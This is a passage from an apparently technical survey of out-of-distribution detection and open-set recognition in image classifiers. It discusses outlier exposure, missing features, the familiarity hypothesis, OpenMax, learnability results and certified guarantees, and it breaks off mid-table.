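In 2025, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether an unknown class works on inputs that resemble its training outliers. They trained a small network on pictures from CIFAR-100, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, and tested it on the remaining classes. They estimated how similar the classes were by comparing the numerical representations that BERT, a language model, gave to their names.

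The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. A bottle is similar to a cup, while a hamster has more in common with a porcupine than with a cup or a skyscraper. The experiment is an extreme case, since any varied collection of outliers would probably include some small animals. The similarity measure is also based on words instead of pictures, so "mouse" might be close to "keyboard" because people mention both when discussing computers, although the photographs show the animal.

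Even so, the example shows that relative similarity matters. A hamster is not very similar to a porcupine, but it is more similar to a porcupine than to the outliers. An ideal network with an unknown class makes the same comparison, which is why the one in the earlier example accepted the novel input at −6.

This also accounts for the results with hunting dogs. A bear resembles the 30 known breeds about as much as the 31 outlier breeds, so training gives the network no reason to class it as an outlier. With mixed classes, the known classes, the outliers and the unseen unknowns come from similar groups, and an unseen animal may well be closer to a known animal than to any outlier. But a car is more like the varied objects in ImageNet-O than like an apple leaf.

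Similarity does not explain all of these results. With all dog breeds as the known classes, the entropic loss greatly improved the rejection of vehicles, food and other objects, although these are not much more like a wild animal than like a dog. One possible explanation is that separating dogs from other four-legged animals requires features that all dogs share and that objects also lack. To separate one hunting breed from another, a network may only need details such as coat colour. This would fit the earlier finding that training with letters helps a digit classifier reject photographs. But the ordinary network rejected the objects equally well when scored by its largest logit, so softmax may have hidden what the network could already do.

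The ImageNet experiments also show roughly how much overlap can inflate a benchmark. If the test for hunting dogs had included only new photographs of the outlier breeds, the unknown class would have appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.16, but the same network showed no gain on animals it had not trained on. The CIFAR tests lie between these cases, because their outliers were not meant to include the test classes but probably included many similar pictures. Some of their gains may carry over to new kinds of input, but the tests cannot show how much.

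Bisgin and colleagues recommend training on outliers when a designer knows which irrelevant inputs the system will encounter most often. For a camera that counts birds at a feeder, the designer could train on photographs of squirrels, cats and empty feeders. The unknown class would then help with common irrelevant inputs, even if it didn't help with rare ones.

For rarer inputs, similarity is hard to judge in advance. Shah expected cars to be easier than flowers for a network trained on leaves, but the two were about equally hard for most methods. Palechor and colleagues caution that classes close together in WordNet may not look alike. Testing a network on whole groups of outliers held out of training gives a better estimate than testing it on new images from familiar groups, but the estimate depends on how closely the real unknowns resemble the held-out groups.

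How a method uses its outliers can also affect how it handles an input that resembles neither the known classes nor the outliers. RecOE, the 2026 method by Shen and colleagues, reconstructs an input once from the outlier directions and once from the known-input directions, and its score is the first error minus the second. If neither set reconstructs the input well, both errors are large and the score should be close to zero. Known inputs should score well above zero, so a suitable threshold could reject the novel input, whereas a network with an unknown class might classify it as known with high confidence. This works only if the network gives the novel input different features from those of known inputs, because no score computed from identical features can separate them.

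## Features the network never learned

A network that only has to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart can recognise a cat without learning much about cats. Fur and four legs may be enough, since the other two classes have neither. Li and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 on these three classes of CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of the test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a score based on distance from the average features of each class gave an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

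A better score cannot make up for features the network never learned, because softmax probabilities, energies and distances between features all depend on the image only through its features h(x). If a cat and a dog have the same features, every such score gives them the same value. If dogs produce each combination of features as often as cats do, any threshold that accepts 95% of the cats also accepts 95% of the dogs. When the two feature distributions overlap only partly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applied to the features, implies that no score computed from them can have a higher AUROC than the ratio of the two feature densities.

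Bayesian methods applied to fixed features have the same limit. Li and colleagues classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As they added training data, the range narrowed and the detection of unknown inputs got worse, approaching that of an ordinary classifier. More photographs of known classes reduce uncertainty about the weights without adding the missing features.

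### An oracle that has seen the unknown inputs

In most networks, the features of known and unknown images partly overlap. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both groups, then tested it on further images from the same collections. A real detector never trains on labelled examples of the unknowns it will face, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible. If the oracle has an AUROC of 0.90, the irreducible error is 10%.

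They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-OOD, close-up textures and iNaturalist nature photographs as the unknown images. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate known from unknown images. Ambiguous test images are probably not the main reason, because *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes selecting the unknown categories by hand to remove ambiguous ones.

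"Irreducible" is slightly too strong. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance. Because it is a linear classifier, it can draw only one flat boundary. It would fail on the earlier single-feature example, where cats were at −1, dogs at 1 and outliers at −5 and 5, even though the feature separates the groups perfectly. The oracle also uses only the features just before the last layer, and earlier layers may retain details that these features have lost. But it learns from labelled examples of the unknowns, which gives it a large advantage over any real detector, which has to work without labelled examples of the unknowns it will meet.

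### Irrelevant features

Real detectors do worse than the oracle even when the features contain the necessary information. A distance score adds up an input's deviations in many directions, most of which may be unrelated to what makes the input unusual.

Suppose the features vary in 100 independent directions, each following a normal distribution among known inputs, and an unknown class is shifted by three standard deviations in only one of them. Scoring inputs by the size of their deviation in that direction alone would give an AUROC of about 0.97. Scoring them by the sum of squared deviations in all 100 directions would give about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 hides most of the difference.

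Li and colleagues measured this effect with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance in each direction by how much the known inputs vary in it. They computed the main directions of variation in the known and unknown features together, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best AUROC on those unknowns. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the distance score and the oracle.

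Choosing these directions requires the unknown images, and the best directions differ from one kind of unknown to another. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse. Two published methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only known data. On the transformers, they performed little or no better than the plain distance.

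A learned unknown class has the same problem, because a network trained on outliers such as cups and skyscrapers learns only the features that separate those outliers from the known classes.

### What narrow training discards

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider networks whose known classes all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Knowing whether an image is an X-ray does not help the network identify the disease, because every training image is one, but it would immediately show that a holiday photograph is unknown.

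Their theorem describes an ideal network that balances accuracy against compression by minimising

$$I(x; z) - \beta \, I(z; y),$$

where z is the network's internal representation of the input x, y is the label, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Now split x into features that identify the class and features that identify the domain, and assume that the two are independent. Retaining information about the domain increases the first term, but it cannot help with the label, because the domain is the same in every training example. The best representation therefore contains no information about the domain. As an illustration, Yang and colleagues suggest that a network might class Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

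Real networks do not compress this thoroughly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary cross-entropy training provides no gradient to preserve features that all the known classes share. This does not by itself erase those features, so some domain information may survive. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% against handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images. The apple-leaf classifier described earlier, which was close to chance at rejecting cars, may have failed for the same reason.

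This problem is easy to miss on the usual benchmarks. The classes in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from many settings, so training preserves features that identify the setting because they also help tell the classes apart.

Training without labels does not, in principle, avoid the problem. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) points out that such training still has an objective, and that a network compressing its inputs will discard information that this objective does not require. The paper's guarantee of failure applies only when the unknowns include everything outside the known data, and methods trained without labels can do well on common benchmarks.

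### The familiarity hypothesis

Networks still reject many objects they have no features for. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, they do so mainly because familiar features are missing, and only rarely because they detect something new. A network trained on cats and dogs may have no feature for wings, but an aeroplane also lacks fur, ears and paws, so fewer familiar features are active and the largest logit is lower.

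In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang and colleagues found that unknown images had shorter feature vectors than known ones, both for CIFAR-10 and for bird species. Dhamija and colleagues had already found the same for digits. In a network with six known classes from CIFAR-10, about ten features had activations above 1 for known images, compared with about six for unknown images.

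A more direct test used photographs for which the outline of each object was available. Blurring the object in a photograph of a known class lowers the values of the features that respond to it, which identifies those features. The network was trained on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and tested on 857 photographs of new classes, such as cats and buses. Weaker responses from the object features accounted for virtually all the variation in the largest logit. In the photograph with the lowest score, they reduced the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical known image, while all other features together reduced it by 1.3.

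The hypothesis also predicts specific errors. Hiding part of a known object removes familiar features, so the network should reject it as new. Blurring the known objects in the same photographs lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The network should accept a photograph of a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the largest logit high. A robot that asked for help whenever this logit was low might stop for a half-hidden cup but not for an unfamiliar tool beside a fully visible cup.

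A third kind of error occurs when a new class closely resembles a known one. The new class has most of the familiar features, so the network confuses it with the known class at high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

If the hypothesis is right, a network with more specific features should reject better. This held in a test on CIFAR-100 with 10 known and 10 new classes. Training on the other 80 classes as well, with their labels, raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score used only the logits of the 10 known classes. This method requires a separate label for each kind of outlier, rather than one unknown label for all of them, so the network has to learn how the outliers differ. However, CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in groups of five, such as large carnivores, so the 80 additional classes almost certainly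 included close relatives of the new ones. The gain might be smaller for new classes without such relatives.

### Backgrounds as shortcuts

Some of the features a network learns may belong to an object's surroundings rather than the object. If every boat in the training set is on water, water becomes evidence for "boat". The network may then label an unknown object floating on a lake as a boat, and may reject a boat on a trailer even though boats are a known class.

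Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BackMix* with photographs of everyday scenes, using 12 known and 6 unknown classes. They trained one network on the original photographs, another on objects cut out and placed on plain grey, and a third on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs. The table gives the accuracy on the known classes in ordinary photographs, followed by three AUROCs.

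| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | AUROC, ordinary photographs | AUROC, backgrounds erased | AUROC, iNaturalist as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Objects on grey | 18% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Objects on swapped backgrounds | 76% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

A network trained on images without backgrounds failed on ordinary photographs. Training with swapped backgrounds worked better, although the AUROC on ordinary photographs rose only slightly and accuracy fell by 4 points. The AUROC rose much more, from 0.59 to 0.84, when the known objects also had swapped backgrounds at test time and the unknown photographs were unaltered. That comparison is less convincing, because a network trained on pasted images could use signs of pasting to recognise the known objects.

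The paper's method uses the network's own responses to estimate where the object in a second image is, so it does not need object outlines. It masks the quarter of the pixels that respond most strongly and pastes a square patch from the rest into the first image, which keeps its label. With six classes of CIFAR-10 known and four unknown, this raised the AUROC of a softmax threshold from 0.68 to 0.91. The 0.68 baseline was unusually low. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, an ordinary network without any such method reached 0.92 on the same kind of test. The method raised the AUROC of two stronger systems by 0.003 to 0.049.

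### Do better classifiers reject better?

If more accurate networks learn richer features, they should also be better at rejecting unknown inputs. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones, across three training methods and the standard small benchmarks. They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image distortions and other standard techniques. Using its largest logit to decide which inputs to reject matched or beat specialised methods, and gave the best results to date on four of six benchmarks.

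Across different types of network on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Within a single family, the ResNets, it was almost perfect.

Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have better calibrated probabilities, so low confidence becomes a more reliable sign of a new class. This can only be part of the explanation, because good calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee low confidence on unknown ones. Under the familiarity hypothesis, more accurate networks may also detect new classes better because finer distinctions between known classes require more specific features, which new objects are less likely to activate.

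Higher accuracy goes with better detection of unknown images only up to a point. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and averaged the results of 21 detection methods on eight collections of unknown images. Up to the original version's accuracy of 76%, more accurate networks generally had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.38. Above 76%, the correlation was −0.08.

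Most networks in the first range were trained to resist deliberately manipulated images, which lowers their accuracy. The second correlation is so weak that it mostly shows that further accuracy no longer helped. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training techniques such as blending images together. These techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. Detection methods that depend on the logits declined most. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, hardly declined, which fits the idea that these layers retain information the final features have lost.

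Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked this partly because they compared networks of different types and sizes. A larger network can improve both accuracy and rejection, but a new training technique may improve only accuracy. Higher accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has become better at rejecting unknown inputs.

### Pretraining on almost everything

Pretraining on a broad collection of data addresses the lack of features more directly. Li and colleagues repeated the oracle experiment with networks of increasing size and found that the irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly. It was still above 5% for the largest network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which learned from unlabeled internet-scale image data. The best of six ordinary scores always did worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features accounted for much of the gap.

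Networks pretrained on images with captions gave mixed results. With softmax scores, a large CLIP network had an FPR95 of 69% on ImageNet-OOD, better than a ResNet-50 (77%) but worse than the largest DINOv2 network (56%), though these networks also differ in size. On textures, a network with CLIP pretraining accepted 66% of the unknown images, while one of the same type and size without it accepted 59%. With the largest logit as the score, they accepted 53% and 54%. These tests used CLIP as an ordinary classifier, whereas Liznerski and colleagues had used it to match pictures to text.

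The "unseen" classes in such results may also have appeared in the pretraining data. In the ImageNet comparison by Vaze and colleagues, one vision transformer rejected unknown classes better than its accuracy would predict, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contained those classes. The jump in AUROC that Li and colleagues found for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K has the same explanation. An internet-scale collection very probably includes pictures of most ImageNet-OOD categories too, which makes the remaining 5% more striking.

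Exposure to unknown objects during training is an advantage for a system that will mostly encounter everyday objects, since the network has features for many of the things it should reject. The test result is misleading only when a designer takes it as evidence about objects that no one has photographed before. The 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues compared avoid this ambiguity because all were trained on ImageNet alone.

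Further training can also undo the benefit. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on data from single domains, such as medical or satellite images. They compared it with unchanged DINOv2 features, using distance to the training images as the score.

| Network | FPR95, images from outside the domain | FPR95, new classes within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 38.9% | 61.8% |
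| Pretrained and left unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The unchanged features almost always detected images from outside the domain, but they were poor at recognising a new class within it, because broad pretraining had not taught the network the necessary fine distinctions. Yang and colleagues therefore use both networks in sequence. The unchanged network first rejects anything unlike the training images, using a threshold that accepts 99% of those images, and the fine-tuned network then looks for new classes among the rest. If the domain is X-rays, the first step should reject a holiday photograph but will usually accept an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease. Whether the second step rejects that X-ray depends on the features the fine-tuned network learned from the known diseases.

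## Bounding the known classes, and what can be proved

The unchanged network in the last experiment rejected images by their distance from the training data and never trained on outliers. Other methods also describe the known classes tightly and reject everything outside that description, so in principle they need no examples of the unknown.

In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues formalised open space risk, the danger of giving known labels to inputs far from the training examples. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that this definition does not specify how to measure distance or whether to measure it between pixels or features.

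In the earlier network with a single feature, cats lie near −1 and dogs near 1. An ordinary classifier labels everything below 0 "cat" and everything above 0 "dog", so nearly all the space it labels lies far from any training example. If it accepts only inputs within 0.5 of −1 or 1, the accepted space shrinks to two short intervals, and it rejects the outliers at −5 and 5, which a single unknown class could not separate from the cats and dogs using this feature.

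### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax replaces the softmax step of a trained classifier. It uses distances to compute the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, rather than learning that probability from outliers.

The first step is to average the logits of the correctly classified training photographs in each class. Each average contains one number per known class. The average for hammerhead sharks, for example, has high values for "great white shark" and for whales, and a low value for "baseball".

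The second step is to measure how far each of these photographs lies from the average of its class, and to fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiment). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests this type of curve. The fitted curve turns a distance d beyond τ into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class:

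$$w(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d - \tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}},$$

where τ, λ and κ come from the fit.

For a new photograph, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the largest logits and lowers each logit according to its outlier probability. If $z_i$ is the i-th largest logit, the new values are

$$\hat z_i = z_i\left(1 - \frac{10 - i}{10}\, w_i\right), \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i\, \frac{10 - i}{10}\, w_i.$$

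Whatever the known classes lose goes to "unknown". Softmax over all the classes and "unknown" then gives the final probabilities. (One formula printed in the paper has the reduction shrink with distance, which contradicts the paper's own description. The version here follows the description.)

Suppose a network with ten known classes gives the aeroplane logits of 6.0 for "dog", 2.5 for "cat" and 0 for the rest. Ordinary softmax assigns "dog" a probability of 95%. If the aeroplane lies so far from both class averages that w is 0.9 for each, OpenMax lowers the "dog" logit to 1.14 and the "cat" logit to 0.70, and gives "unknown" a logit of 6.66, which makes its probability 98%. With w at 0.5, that probability would be only about 50%, so the result depends heavily on the Weibull fit.

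Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a classifier for the thousand ImageNet classes. They used 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 photographs of other classes, and 15,000 "fooling images", artificial patterns that networks classify with near-certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, a gain of about 4 percentage points. It did especially well on fooling images. A pattern designed to get a high logit for "hammerhead shark" usually lacks the high logits for other sharks that hammerhead photographs produce, so its logits are far from the average for those photographs.

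An unfamiliar species of shark does have those high values, so OpenMax will probably accept it. Bendale and Boult therefore also reject inputs whose highest probability is low. They proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only when distance is measured between logits. An unknown object can still have the same logits as a known one, especially if the network never learned the features that distinguish them. In the later ImageNet tests, OpenMax helped when the known classes were all dogs but hardly at all when they were mixed.

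OpenMax also relies on some examples of the unknown. Bendale and Boult recommend using a sample of unknown images to choose the rejection threshold, the number of distances for the Weibull fit and the number of logits to adjust.

### Distances to centres and neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, treats each class as an ellipsoid around its average features. If photographs of dogs form two equal groups on some feature, around 0 and around 10, their average is 5. An input at 5 is then rated the most typical dog on that feature, although none of the dog photographs have values near 5.

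Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest training examples instead. They can follow a class of any shape and would reject the input at 5. But they need examples close to every input they should accept, so a dog of a rare breed may look unknown.

Neither distance helps with an unknown input whose features match those of a known class. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that methods with a single threshold commonly accept such inputs with high confidence, and that stronger feature extractors can make this worse. Their alternative checks whether there is enough evidence specific to the predicted class to accept the input, and it uses no unknown examples for tuning.

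### Why no detector works for every unknown

If any kind of unknown input can fall inside the fixed region that a detector accepts, the detector could accept every unknown it receives, because all of them could be of that kind. The region is safe only if no unknown input can fall inside it, and nobody can identify such a region from known examples alone. Accepting only exact copies of training images would be safe, but it would also reject nearly every new photograph of a known class, such as cats.

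A score has the same weakness if it gives different inputs the same value. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, for any such score, some other distribution produces the same scores as the known data. For example, known inputs might follow a normal distribution around 0, with distance from 0 as the score. An unknown class could contain only positive numbers but have the same distribution of distances. A threshold that rejects 5% of the known inputs would then reject 5% of the unknown ones, which is no better than chance.

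Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when detection is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on labelled known inputs, gets closer to the lowest error its family of classifiers allows as its training data grow. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if every pair is allowed, unless the family of classifiers is trivial.

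The trouble arises when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unknown ones from 8 to 18, so that 20% of each group lies between 8 and 10. If 10% of all inputs are unknown, accepting inputs in the overlap misjudges 2% of all inputs and rejecting them misjudges 18%. If 90% are unknown, the figures swap. The training set contains only known inputs and is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the better choice in both.

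Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two groups don't overlap, if the family of classifiers has limited flexibility, as a neural network of fixed size does. For fully connected networks, they found that detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. With a single known class, the family of classifiers must also include almost every possible way to divide these images into known and unknown, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

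### Assumptions that make detection learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result. In its example, the unknown class is a single number between 0 and 1, and known inputs can take any other value in this range. No finite sample of known inputs is enough to identify the missing number. The classifiers needed are very simple, so the example also disproves the 2022 paper's conjecture that this kind of simplicity would be enough. If half of all inputs are unknown, every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% in some case where known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

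They also relaxed the definition of learnability, so that the number of examples an algorithm needs may depend on the known classes. Several cases then become learnable.

| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable under the relaxed definition? | Can one fixed number of examples suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of a given minimum size | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
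| No overlap, and one group's density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, with a continuous distribution of known inputs | Yes | No |

A simple algorithm works when there is a gap between known and unknown inputs. If the gap is wider than 1 and a training photograph of a cat has a feature value of 3, no unknown input can lie between 2 and 4. The detector accepts everything within a distance of 1 from any training example, so it never accepts an unknown input. At first it rejects many cats, but each new example enlarges the accepted region. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds when such a gap exists and inputs lie in a limited region.

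If the region of known inputs is convex, the detector can accept every point that lies between training examples. This fails if most known inputs lie on the region's edge, for instance on a circle, because a polygon drawn through finitely many points on a circle leaves out nearly all of the circle.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like these. That is plausible for far unknowns, but Fang and colleagues note that near unknowns may overlap with the known classes, and they call the feasibility of detecting them an open question. The gap must also exist in the features the detector uses. In the three-class network described earlier, there was almost no gap between dogs and cats, however different the photographs were.

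### Unlabelled data that contain the new classes

A designer who cannot label unknown examples may still be able to collect an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown ones. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples. The program has a clean training set of known species and an unlabelled sample in which a share α of the insects belong to new species. Biologists may be able to estimate α from experience.

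An ordinary anomaly detector first scores all the insects, with high scores for unusual ones. Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of clean examples that score below a threshold t, and $F_m(t)$ the same share for the mixture. The share of new species that score below t must then be

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1 - \alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose α is 20%, and 90% of the clean insects and 73% of the mixture score below some threshold. Then $F_a$ is (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.2 = 0.05, so an alarm above this threshold catches 95% of the insects from new species and falsely flags 10% of the known insects. The designer can calculate this without identifying any of the insects from new species.

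The guarantee needs a great deal of data when new species are rare. Liu and colleagues' formula for the number of examples in each of the two sets is

$$n > \frac{(2 - \alpha)^2}{2\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon^2}\;\ln\frac{2}{1 - \sqrt{1 - \delta}},$$

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and ε is the allowed shortfall in the detection rate. With both at 0.05, about 7,900 examples are enough if half the mixture is new. At 10% the number is about 315,000, and at 1% about 35 million. An upper bound on α can replace its exact value, but a loose bound causes more false alarms.

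In theory, the detection rate does not depend on the quality of the anomaly detector. A useless detector would still catch 95% of the new species, by raising an alarm for about 95% of all insects. The more restrictive assumption is that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. The share of unknowns may change, but the guarantee does not cover a species that first arrives next year.

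*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses past discoveries to estimate how often new classes will appear. The method outputs a set of possible labels, which can include a "joker" that stands for every class not yet seen. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over all inputs.

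The simplest version decides about the joker from the number of classes seen exactly once, $M_1$, among n labelled examples. It computes

$$\frac{M_1 + 1}{n + 1},$$

which is close to the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next class is new. If 49 species appear once among 999 insects, the value is 5%. The joker stays in the set unless this value is small enough. Other versions also use the features of the new input.

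Ordinary methods of this kind leave out the joker and can fall far short of their guarantees. In one example by Xie and colleagues, half of all new inputs belong to new classes, so a nominal 90% guarantee delivers at most 50%. But the guarantee that Xie and colleagues offer assumes that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption suits a continuing survey of insects, but not a cat-and-dog classifier moved to an airport.

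### Abstaining when the test inputs are available

Some guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the test inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one for binary classifiers that may abstain. The algorithm needs the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject, because with any fixed region of acceptance, an adversary could find one input that the classifier accepts and mislabels, and submit it repeatedly.

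The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the same family for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. The training data is not enough to determine which of the two is right, so Rejectron rejects the inputs on which they differ and repeats the search.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a rule that labels numbers positive if they lie in some interval. If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between them, but rejecting every gap would reject nearly every new input. An algorithm that has the test inputs can reject only gaps that contain more than, say, five of them, and label everything else negative. The positive interval fits inside a single gap, so the algorithm makes at most five errors.

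The guarantee limits the sum of two rates, errors on accepted test inputs and rejections of inputs like those in training. Both rates become small as the amount of data grows. The guarantee cannot set a fixed limit on rejections of test inputs, because an algorithm may have to reject them all if they are all unfamiliar.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead give each abstention a fixed cost c, as in Chow's rule. Their algorithm considers every classifier in the family that fits the training labels, and chooses its abstentions to minimise the cost in the worst of these cases. The expected cost per input is at most

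$$c \times D + \frac{2d \log_2(3n)}{n},$$

where D is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap), d measures the flexibility of the family, and n is the number of examples in each set. With c = 0.2, D = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The first term is what it would cost to abstain on exactly the unfamiliar 10% of inputs, if someone pointed them out.

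Both results assume that a single rule from the chosen family labels the training and test inputs correctly. This assumption makes sense for a lung scan with signs of a new disease, which is still either normal or abnormal. An aeroplane has no correct label under a cat-or-dog rule, so the bounds do not directly apply to it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the training labels and works with any number of classes. In a small experiment with lower-case letters as the known data, most of the inputs it rejected were capitals or had been chosen by an adversary.

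Theoretical work in 2026 has focused on efficient algorithms and on labels that no rule fits perfectly. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole test set can be converted into one that rejects single inputs. If no rule fits both the training and test labels, some error is unavoidable, and rejecting more inputs lowers the bound on it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a method that trains a classifier, then uses training and test inputs to select which predictions to keep. The method's error bound also includes terms for how badly the best rule fits the labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter goal for methods that may reject the whole test set, and shows that reaching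 it is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect labels. Some of these problems may therefore take too long to solve even with enough data.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea from single labels to sequences of actions. A program learns to imitate an expert, such as a driver, from recordings of situations and actions in one environment. It must then act in a new environment, for which it has only recordings of the situations, such as dashcam videos without the steering commands. The program picks one policy that fits the recorded actions and a few others, called validators, that fit them equally well. When deployed, it follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

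Goel and colleagues prove that, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the program rarely stops in the old environment and does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. The number of recordings required need not grow with the length of the task if serious errors are rare. The proof counts only penalties incurred before the program stops and assigns none to stopping. That assumption may suit a warehouse robot better than a car on a motorway.

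### Certified low confidence

A different type of guarantee limits the network's confidence in particular parts of the input space. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, model the densities of known inputs and outliers with sums of bell curves, and combine them with an ordinary softmax classifier:

$$p_c(x) = p(i|x)\, \text{softmax}_c(x) + \big(1 - p(i|x)\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

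This is the same prediction that an ideal network learns from outlier exposure, but here an explicit formula supplies p(i|x), the probability that the input is known. The bell curves for outliers must be wider than those for known inputs, so that the density for known inputs shrinks faster with distance. Far from the training data, the prediction then approaches an even split between the classes, even if the softmax part gives one class all the probability.

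In the earlier example, known inputs followed N(0,1) and outliers N(6,1), and the ideal network accepted a novel input at −6. Doubling the model's standard deviation for outliers to 2 lowers the probability of "known" at −10 to about 3 in 100 million, but at −6 it is still 67%. The guarantee applies only far enough from the data, and Meinke and Hein's theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

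They also derived an upper bound on confidence that holds for every image within some distance of a given one. For a network with ten classes, they found regions around images of random noise where confidence in any class could not exceed 11%. When they searched the same regions for images that fooled other detectors, each of those detectors failed on at least one dataset. But ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects may lie outside these regions, because the method measures distance between pixel values.

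*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) computes upper limits on confidence around outliers by another method, interval bound propagation. If every pixel may change by up to, say, 0.01, the method calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, and then the upper limit on the confidence. Training lowers this limit for the outliers. A digit classifier trained this way also had guaranteed low confidence on many handwritten letters, although it had never trained on letters.

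This transfer to letters is an experimental result that the mathematics did not guarantee. Each certificate covers one image and its close variations, and computing it requires having that image. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines such ceilings with low confidence far from the training data, with almost no loss of accuracy. No certificate covers the large space of images between these certified neighborhoods and the region far from the training data.

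### What takes the place of knowledge about the unknown

Each guarantee relies on some assumption or extra data in place of labelled examples of every unknown.

| Approach | What it relies on | A case it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
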